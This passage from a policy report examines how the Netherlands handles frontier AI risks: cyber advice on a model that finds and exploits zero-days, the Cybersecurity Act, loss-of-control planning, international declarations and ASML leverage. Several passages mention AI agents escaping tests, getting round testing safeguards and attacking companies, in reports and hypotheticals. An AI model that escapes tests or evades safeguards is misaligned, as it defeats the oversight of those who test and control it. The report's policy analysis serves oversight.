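- Invest in computing power and strategic industries, and raise research spending to at least 3% of GDP, from 2.23% in 2023.
- Appoint a coordinating minister of digital affairs under the prime minister's office.

The last recommendation is the most relevant to frontier AI. The minister would have a small staff from all the other ministries, look ahead to new risks and publish an annual overview that included safety incidents. Such an office could quickly decide who should respond to a dangerous model, but none of the seven recommendations would create a team to test one.

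### What the NCSC advised about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the Mythos 5 model that a US export order later took offline. According to Techzine's *Dutch government warns against controversial Anthropic Mythos model*, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet, in major operating systems and browsers. One of the flaws had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic limited access to a group of more than forty organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work. Experts expected similar capabilities to become more widely available within six to eighteen months, so from October 2026 at the earliest.

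The NCSC advised organisations to get their basic security in order and to install security updates much faster, because delays of days or weeks were no longer acceptable. It also told them to expect faster and more automated attacks, and said defenders can use AI too, for instance to detect unusual network behaviour.

This is sensible advice, and the NCSC did not need access to Mythos to give it. But following it carries a risk, because a hospital that installs an update without testing it first may disable its own equipment. How much of that risk the hospital should accept depends on how quickly an attacker with a model like Mythos can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. Testers with access to Mythos could estimate that speed.

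On 30 June Aerdts wrote that such models would certainly change the pace of attack and defence, but that nobody could establish their real impact without public technical details. Ireland was in a similar position. Its NCSC reviewed what Anthropic had published and noted that the model was unavailable for independent testing.

However, the UK's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. The AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, refers to the results and to the NCSC's advice in *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions* (2026). According to GRC Report's *AI Compresses the Cybersecurity Timeline, Dutch Regulator Warns*, the AFM pointed to progress in multi-step attacks and warned that organisations could have much less time to install updates.

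The cabinet's answers to parliament on 1 June, 30 June and 31 August do not mention the British evaluation, so the government could have learned more about Mythos from it without running its own tests. This weakens the case for a Dutch institute that would repeat British work, but not the case for testing models on software used only in the Netherlands.

### The claim that frontier access is often unnecessary

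Two MPs, El Boujdaini of D66 and Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA, asked whether governments should get access to Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers did. Van Weel and Aerdts (2026) recommended restraint in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd*. They argued that independent research had shown that access to frontier models was often unnecessary, and that such access could make the state more dependent on foreign suppliers. They also argued that AI could find flaws safely without tying the user to one supplier.

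The ministers did not name the research. When Aerdts repeated the claim in August, she referred only to the June answers, so nobody can check which models the researchers compared or what tasks they set. As evidence for a related claim, that much of a model's ability comes from its harness (the software around it), the ministers cited the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The code can show how extensive the harness is, but not how well a weaker model would perform with it.

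The claim is plausible if it is only about finding flaws. A fairly ordinary model may recognise a mistake in a short piece of code that a researcher has already selected. It is harder to find the same mistake in an entire operating system, and harder still to turn it into a working attack. Techzine reported that Mythos succeeded at turning flaws into attacks 72.4% of the time, while Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, had a success rate of almost zero. Mythos also produced 181 working attacks on part of the Firefox browser. These are presumably Anthropic's own figures, but they suggest that models that differ little in finding flaws can differ greatly in exploiting them.

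The AFM's evidence, as summarised by GRC Report, partly supports the cabinet. It includes progress by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the danger does not come from Mythos alone. But because GPT-5.5 is a frontier model too, its results do not show that less advanced models are just as useful to attackers. The tests also took place in controlled environments, and a real network may have defenders who notice the attack.

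The cabinet's reasons therefore apply more to relying on Mythos for daily security work than to testing it, because a few weeks of tests would not make the state dependent on Anthropic. In August Aerdts also conceded that, over time, companies without frontier models might become less able to find and fix flaws in their own software.

In *Mythos highlights the need for European cooperation on AI* (2026), TNO was more concerned about European software makers, because Anthropic had shared the model only with large American technology companies. It called for a joint European effort to make software secure by design. That would reduce the need for hurried updates, but it would take years and do little for software already in use. In the meantime, Dutch users benefit when Microsoft fixes its products, but a Dutch company that makes control software for bridges has to find the flaws in its own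 products with other tools.

### What the Cybersecurity Act requires

The Cybersecurity Act (Cyberbeveiligingswet) implements the EU's NIS2 directive on the security of important organisations. Its duty of care requires vital operators, government bodies and other organisations it covers to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to their networks and information systems. Aerdts confirmed that this duty also covers the frontier models these organisations use.

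Article 9 of the decree under the Act requires an operator's continuity plan to cover the risk that a model suddenly becomes unavailable. Article 17 requires the operator to consider whether its measures are still sufficient if the NCSC or another computer emergency team warns it about a relevant flaw or threat.

A water company that uses a frontier model to sort fault reports could, for example, plan to have staff take over the work, or it could keep an open model on its own computers. The Act leaves that choice to the company.

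Aerdts said these plans are left to operators because operators know their own systems best and their needs differ. The NCSC advises them on writing a continuity plan and identifying digital dependencies. This division of work is reasonable, since a ministry could hardly write good plans for hundreds of different organisations.

But an operator can see only its own plan. If fifty operators intend to switch from one American model to another, a single export order that covers both models would defeat all fifty plans. The regulators could find such overlaps, without writing anyone's plan, by asking operators which models they depend on and what they would use instead. The cabinet would also learn how much of the country's vital infrastructure relies on the same few developers.

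Operators also have to assess how frontier models change the threat from attackers. Van Weel and Aerdts wrote that models such as Mythos would be part of each organisation's continuous risk assessment. A water company, for example, would have to judge a danger whose size the cabinet could not establish, so it needs something more specific from the government than a general warning.

### Autonomous assistants

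The security bodies had a smaller role in the response to OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant. On 6 February 2026 the CDA's Zwinkels submitted questions about an article that called such an assistant a "disaster waiting to happen". The AP published its warning six days later. Aerdts did not reply to the questions until 29 April, in *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026).

She shared the concerns about security, privacy and human control, and advised people not to use experimental assistants on systems with confidential or privacy-sensitive data. She named the AP and the RDI as regulators that monitor AI risks, but did not mention the NCSC or the intelligence services. A 2025 survey of generative AI in government had found no signs that public bodies often used such assistants, so the immediate risk to the state was probably limited.

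OpenClaw was an easier case than Mythos because it was publicly available. The AP could warn people without first negotiating with a developer.

Zwinkels also asked how people would stay in control when critical sectors used such assistants. Aerdts referred to the AI Act, under which people must be able to understand, monitor and stop a high-risk system. But since the Omnibus, those requirements do not apply to critical infrastructure until December 2027. A grid operator that installs an agent this winter must still follow the Cybersecurity Act, but that law contains no equally specific rules on human control.

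Other sectors have their own arrangements. In health care, the practitioner remains responsible for medical decisions. In defence, an advisory committee checks new weapons and methods against international law before the minister decides whether the armed forces may use them. Both arrangements are designed for systems that a Dutch organisation chooses to use, so they offer little protection against an AI agent operated by someone else.

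### Who is responsible for biological risk?

No Dutch body appears to have a public task of finding out whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, although the country does have relevant experts. The Biosecurity Office at RIVM, the national institute for public health, advises organisations that work with dangerous pathogens, and the intelligence services investigate the spread of weapons of mass destruction. These experts might notice a badly secured laboratory or a suspicious purchase, but that is different work from measuring how much a model helps a person without laboratory experience.

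In its answers on Mythos and Fable, the cabinet discusses cyber risks and mentions biotechnology only as a field for investment. Gomes and colleagues say in one sentence that open models could increase misuse in biotechnology, but they don't discuss who should watch for it.

For biological risks, the Netherlands currently relies mainly on the developers' own assessments and on the AI Office and its outside experts. This is easier to defend than it would be for cyber risks, because a model that can explain how to grow a virus is as dangerous in the Netherlands as in the rest of the EU. A separate Dutch test would therefore add little.

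But somebody in the Netherlands has to receive the results, judge what they mean for the country and warn the right laboratories and hospitals. The cabinet could give this task to RIVM, working with the intelligence services, without waiting for a decision on a safety institute.

### Who is responsible for loss of control?

The cabinet has not made clear who would deal with an AI system that causes harm without a hostile person behind it. Nicolaï put his questions to the five cabinet members responsible for the digital economy, defence, the interior, justice and foreign affairs. He asked whether national security law, including a new intelligence services bill then open for consultation, was suitable for such a threat.

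The current intelligence law lets the AIVD investigate people and organisations whose aims or activities give rise to a serious suspicion that they endanger the state. An escaped AI agent is neither a person nor an organisation. The AIVD might be able to investigate the company that built it, but it is uncertain whether carelessness during a test would justify such a suspicion.

If an escaped agent attacked a Dutch port company, the NCSC could treat it like any other cyberattack by helping the company contain the damage, warning others and sharing technical information with foreign partners. The NCSC could not switch off the agent on the developer's servers abroad. The AI Act's rules on human oversight would not help the company either, because it would be the victim and not the user of the system.

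A Dutch testing institute could tell the NCSC in advance how such agents spread and what traces they leave. The NCSC would also benefit from early reports by developers. Members of parliament have asked whether the cabinet will argue in Europe for a duty to report escapes from tests to a regulator and the organisations affected, like the existing duty to report data breaches. Such a duty would cost the Netherlands far less than an institute and fill a gap in the AI Act's rules on incidents.

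Most of the cabinet's answers on this subject come from the economic affairs ministry. In June, the House's public expenditure committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop AI development or regulate it further. The reply from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat began by describing AI as getting better step by step at more and more tasks.

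On 26 October, Aerdts (2026) answered questions from an MP of the SGP, a small Christian party, about warnings from researchers at leading AI companies. Her reply, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*, was also on behalf of the justice minister. The two ministries can therefore speak for the cabinet on loss of control, but neither necessarily has people who can investigate an incident. No answers to Nicolaï's questions are known as of 8 November 2026.

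### The promised letter on national security

In June Aerdts promised to send the House a letter after the summer on the consequences of AI for competitiveness and national security. As of 8 November, no letter with that title is known. The cabinet may regard its AI vision, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which it sent to the House on 6 November, as the promised letter. The vision begins by naming national security among the things AI could profoundly change.

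In the vision, the cabinet treats access to the best AI and protection against its risks as one policy goal. The Rijksoverheid announcement mentions more advanced cyberattacks, disinformation and foreign dependence. The NCSC and the intelligence services already work on the first two. The cabinet could make the vision more useful to them by naming the body that must assess a new frontier model and the minister who must act if the assessment is alarming.

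## How much influence the Netherlands has abroad

Dutch security bodies can help the country withstand an attack, but companies and governments elsewhere decide what frontier models can do and who gets to use them. The Netherlands can affect those decisions only through the EU, other partners or the companies themselves. Its size does not rule this out. Finland and Norway, each with less than a third of the Dutch population, launched an appeal on frontier AI in September 2026 that leaders from every inhabited continent except South America supported. The Dutch government has done something similar for military AI. It also intends to influence civilian frontier models, but has little influence over them so far.

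### The International AI Strategy

On 3 July 2026 Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026), responsible for foreign affairs, foreign trade and the digital economy, sent parliament an international AI strategy. The House had asked for one in a motion of May 2024. The Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* sets three tasks:

- **Competitiveness**: joint European investment, exports and foreign talent, mainly in sectors where the country is already strong, such as chip machines, agriculture and logistics.
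- **Sovereignty**: fewer risky dependencies, and secure access to the most advanced AI models.
- **Responsible and safe use**: international norms, technical standards, human rights and a joint response to AI-driven threats.

The Netherlands wants to work with EU partners to secure access to advanced AI where Europe lacks its own. The strategy does not specify which models, who in the Netherlands should get them, or what Europe would offer in return. These were practical questions when the strategy appeared, two days after Fable 5 came back online.

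On safety, the cabinet wants agreements on how companies develop AI, on transparency and on the response to a crisis. It also wants to explore compute governance with like-minded countries. It lists unpredictable AI systems among the risks, but none of the twelve action lines deals specifically with loss of control.

The Dutch government (2026) lists three "concrete actions" in its English summary: targeted diplomacy, new coalitions and stronger European AI capacity. These are too general to be called concrete, since nobody could check in a year whether the government had carried them out. The full text has a few firmer plans. The government will promote its AI agenda through its chairmanship of the Council of Europe in 2027 and its EU presidency in 2029. It will also give embassies more knowledge of AI and talk more with AI companies, if necessary at political level. It will report to the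 House every two years, so the House will need other ways to follow faster events, such as Fable 5's release, disappearance and return within about three weeks.

The strategy contains no budget or staff numbers, and the AI vision of November 2026 adds little detail on either. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the vision's only funding figure is €120 million for a European project, which the cabinet had already set aside in September. Volt leader Dassen called the vision "a toothless tiger". Diplomacy is much cheaper than supercomputers, so the work may go ahead within existing budgets, but the House cannot tell how many people will do it.

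### What the advisory council had asked for

The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which advises the government and parliament on foreign policy, published five recommendations on AI in June 2025. The Dutch government (2025) fully endorsed the council's analysis in its response of 12 December 2025 and promised to use the advice in the strategy.

| AIV advice | Cabinet response, December 2025 | Strategy, July 2026 |
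|---|---|---|
| Keep the EU's digital rules, make them work against the power of big technology companies, and support European firms | Agreed, but also wanted simpler EU rules | Promotes the AI Act as an example to other countries |
| Lead a group of European countries in building alternative AI capacity, especially with France and Germany | Listed existing cooperation and saw opportunities to lead | Supports joint EU projects; names no leading group |
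| Form one clear vision in which domestic and foreign policy reinforce each other | Considered existing policy coherent | Wants one message across government, but leaves domestic policy out of scope |
| Take the lead in some existing international initiatives | Left the choice to the strategy | Wants a limited number of coalitions, without choosing among them |
| Deepen cooperation with the Global South | Said this needed more work | Wants countries with little AI of their own to benefit too |

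The AIV and the cabinet differ mainly over choosing where to focus. The AIV wanted the Netherlands to lead in a few places, and in December the cabinet said it would pick them in the strategy. In July the cabinet complained that international forums on AI had multiplied quickly, were fragmented and produced agreements with too little effect. It promised to judge each forum on its added value, but named none that it would leave.

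*AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026) noted in March that Dutch reports on AI gave little detail about foreign policy. It recommends that EU countries specialise, and suggests that the Netherlands work with Denmark on AI governance, Germany on robotics and Estonia on digital public services. It lists the algorithm register and a method for assessing how algorithms affect human rights among the Dutch strengths. These are useful to a government that wants to use AI responsibly, but would help less in a discussion with OpenAI about whether a model can break into a power grid.

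### Brussels and the Digital 9+

The EU is the Netherlands' strongest channel for influencing frontier developers, because they want to sell to the EU's 450 million consumers. But the Netherlands has only about 4% of the EU's population, and most EU laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the population, so the Dutch need allies. The Netherlands also has only one of the 27 seats on the AI Board.

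The cabinet says it pushed hard for a robust AI Act. It also sees the fact that OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code of practice for general-purpose models as an indication that European rules can set standards worldwide. Their signing is decent evidence of European influence, but it is impossible to tell from the outcome how much of that influence was Dutch, because every member state and the European Parliament took part in the negotiations.

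The Digital 9+ (D9+) is an informal group of digitally advanced EU countries. In a declaration of 27 March 2025, its ministers called for a European approach in which companies, investors, researchers and foreign partners work together. The Dutch government says private investment in the building blocks of digital technology is essential to this. The declaration may have helped shape European industrial policy, but it has had no visible effect on the supervision of frontier models.

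The Dutch presidency of the Council of the EU in 2029 could matter more. The country holding the presidency chairs most meetings of ministers and looks for compromises. The Commission's report on the AI Act's supervision is due by August 2028, so the Netherlands might chair part of the negotiations on any proposal that follows. It would then have to present itself as neutral, so it should develop its own proposals well before 2029.

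Outside the EU, the Netherlands promotes the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first legally binding international agreement on AI. The Netherlands is also one of the first countries to test the accompanying method for assessing AI systems. This work suits the country's strong legal expertise, but it mainly concerns AI's effects on people's rights and does not give anyone access to a model.

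### Other middle powers

The cabinet's AI vision names Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as "middle powers" that the Netherlands wants to work with, alongside other EU countries. Recent results of such cooperation include two declarations.

The Netherlands has endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the call on 21 September, after incidents in which AI systems got round testing safeguards. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance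 and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at its launch, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. Without the United States, the signatories have no direct authority over most of the leading developers.

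Fewer governments signed the Paris declaration of 9 November, but some of those developers did. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including the Netherlands, France, the UK, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did the American and Chinese governments.

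The companies commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All parties commit to sharing information about incidents, which could include escapes from tests of the kind Senator Nicolaï asked about, but they agree only to explore whether they need a new mechanism for sharing it.

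The promise on outside testing is weaker than the September appeal. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording helps the UK, which has such arrangements, more than the Netherlands, which has none. Dutch officials can still cite the declaration when they ask for access. They would also have to decide who would do the testing, because the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations and the Netherlands has hardly any to contribute.

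Finland, Norway and France initiated these declarations, and there is no public evidence that the Dutch government changed their content. The Dutch signature adds some weight, but calling either declaration a Dutch achievement would overstate the country's role.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Public institutes that test advanced AI models have worked together in an international network since 2024. The network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego, where the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members compare test methods because a model's scores depend heavily on the harness, the software used to run the tests.

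UK AISI (2026) lists ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. The Netherlands takes part only indirectly, through the EU. In July the cabinet announced that the Netherlands would seek to join, but no Dutch membership is known as of 10 November 2026.

France's membership shows that an EU country can have its own place beside the EU, and Kenya's suggests that a member does not need to have a frontier developer. Deciding whom the Netherlands would send is harder, because the network brings together institutes. The advice on a Dutch institute, which Aerdts had expected in September, is now due in December, according to Gore-Langton. In the meantime, TNO or the RDI's lab could perhaps represent the country, if the members agree.

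The RDI already has experience with this kind of cooperation through its support for a worldwide network, started at a UNESCO forum, in which AI regulators exchange knowledge and help one another build capacity. Individual Dutch experts have had influence too. Marietje Schaake and Virginia Dignum sat on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, whose 2024 report led member states to agree on an international scientific panel. That panel published its first thematic brief in September 2026. In both cases, people with recognised expertise were available before the institution existed, but the Netherlands has few such people for dangerous-capability testing.

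### REAIM and military AI

In 2023, at the request of the House, the Netherlands organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. It is the clearest case of the country putting an AI subject on the international agenda. In its letter of 15 December 2025, the Dutch government (2025) described the results:

- At the second summit, which South Korea hosted with Dutch help in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries signed a non-binding Blueprint for Action. It covers subjects such as reliability, traceability and human involvement in the use of autonomous functions.
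- An independent commission that the Netherlands had set up published recommendations for states, armed forces and companies in September 2025.
- The Netherlands and South Korea submitted the first UN resolution on military AI in 2024. The General Assembly adopted it by a large majority, and a second one in 2025 provided for three days of talks in Geneva.

The Netherlands also chaired the UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. The group has been seeking agreement on elements of a possible instrument, including a definition of these weapons and rules on human control. States can give the group a new mandate at a conference in November 2026.

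The Netherlands achieved real diplomatic results on military AI without being a major military power. It started early, found a committed partner in another region and kept working on the issue for several years. It also had relevant experts, for example at the defence academy and in a research lab on the legal and ethical side of military AI.

But the results are mostly texts and meetings, and none shows that an army has changed how it uses AI. The ministers wrote that diverging geopolitical interests limit the prospects for international norms, and that AI is harder to regulate because it has both civilian and military uses.

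The method would also need some adjustment for frontier models. Governments command their armies, so an agreement among governments can in principle change what armies do. But companies develop frontier models, so a Dutch-led process would have to include those companies, as the Paris declaration did. It would also need experts who could propose a good test or judge a company's safety claim, because diplomats can learn the vocabulary in a training course but not these skills.

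### ASML and export licences

ASML, based in Veldhoven, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can still produce fairly advanced chips if a manufacturer exposes the wafer several times.

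Frontier AI depends indirectly on ASML, a Dutch company that sells lithography machines to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia designs, data centre operators buy them, and AI developers use the data centres to train their models.

The EU has a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A company needs a licence from its national authorities to send a listed item outside the EU. The authorities consider the product, the buyer, the intended use and the security risk, and can refuse the licence or attach conditions. A member state may add goods to the list for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 with certain advanced DUV machines. A licence requirement can have the same effect as a ban. ASML, for example, has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

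#### The case for bargaining power

In its AI vision, the cabinet calls ASML a "unique asset in the global AI stack", IO+ reported. In the July strategy, it argued that the chip industry gives the country economic and diplomatic advantages, and that anyone seeking access to advanced AI should consider their strengths in the supply chain as well as their dependencies.

The cabinet's argument can be extended. American developers need more chips every year, and the factories that make those chips need ASML's machines, spare parts and engineers. The United States therefore has a reason to keep the Netherlands satisfied. In return for cooperation on exports, the Dutch could ask for a warning before an American order shuts down a model, or access for Dutch testers.

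Some evidence suggests that ASML makes the Netherlands a more attractive partner. In June 2026 the country joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chips, AI and digital infrastructure that aims to reduce dependence on China. HCC's *Nederland sluit zich aan bij internationale AI-alliantie* attributes the interest in the Netherlands largely to ASML. That same month, Washington had the frontier model Fable 5 switched off without anyone warning the Dutch cabinet. ASML's importance can thus help the Netherlands join an alliance, but it did not secure advance notice of this decision.

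#### Why it is hard to use

ASML gives the Netherlands a poorly targeted way to put pressure on AI developers. To pressure Anthropic, for example, the Netherlands would have to withhold ASML's machines or maintenance from chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. That would hurt everyone who needs advanced chips, including European companies. Withholding new machines would also take time to affect the supply of chips, because installed machines would keep running. Withholding maintenance would have an effect sooner, but would damage trust in ASML for years.

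The United States is better able to resist Dutch pressure because ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a basis for applying its own export rules to them. Dutch restrictions on sales to China followed years of American pressure, although the Dutch government presented them as its own security decisions. On a visit to Washington, foreign trade minister Sjoerdsma had to discuss the Match Act, an American bill that could limit such exports further. So far, other governments have used ASML's position to win concessions from the Netherlands more visibly than the Netherlands has used it to win concessions from them.

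The imbalance extends beyond chips. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) acknowledges that European security still depends heavily on the United States, and warns that the country's leading technology makes its companies vulnerable to outside pressure. Because the cabinet needs American support against Russia, it is unlikely to threaten chip production to get early access to a language model.

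EU law also limits the Netherlands' options. The Netherlands decides on individual export licences, but only the EU can set trade policy, so the Netherlands cannot negotiate its own trade deal with Washington. Licensing is meant to address security risks posed by the export, so refusing a licence to get access to an AI model would be hard to defend in court. An EU anti-coercion law, in force since the end of 2023, allows the EU to restrict exports when another country uses trade to force a policy change. The order against Fable 5 would probably not qualify, because Washington was not trying to make Europe change its policy.

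Finally, much of the harm would fall on ASML. China is an important market for some of its machines, and losing sales there would leave less money for research. Customers who fear political interference would also have more reason to pay for alternatives. If those alternatives succeeded, the Netherlands would lose the advantage it was trying to use.

ASML is more useful to the Netherlands for cooperating with other countries than for threatening them. The cabinet wants to explore compute governance, and any agreement to limit or monitor large training runs would need reliable information about where advanced chips come from. If the Netherlands knows which factories have the machines needed to make these chips, it could help provide that information, and other governments would have a reason to invite it to the negotiations.

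### Results and intentions

The Netherlands has been most successful at getting other countries to discuss a subject and agree on a text. REAIM and the UN resolutions are the best examples, and Dutch supervisors have done something similar on a smaller scale with the regulators' network. The country can probably also influence EU rules when it finds allies early, though its own contribution is hard to separate from theirs.

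The Netherlands has been much less successful when another party would have to give something up. No developer is known to have offered the Dutch state an unreleased model, and the US government gave it no say over the export order. The strategy's plans for access to advanced models, compute governance and membership of the evaluation network are all still unrealised. The two declarations are recent, so they may yet have an effect.

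Joining the evaluation network would be the cheapest of these plans. It would take a handful of people who can run tests themselves, and the extra AI money proposed for 2027 could pay for roughly that many. If the network still turned the Netherlands down, the cabinet would at least learn what its partners expect it to contribute.
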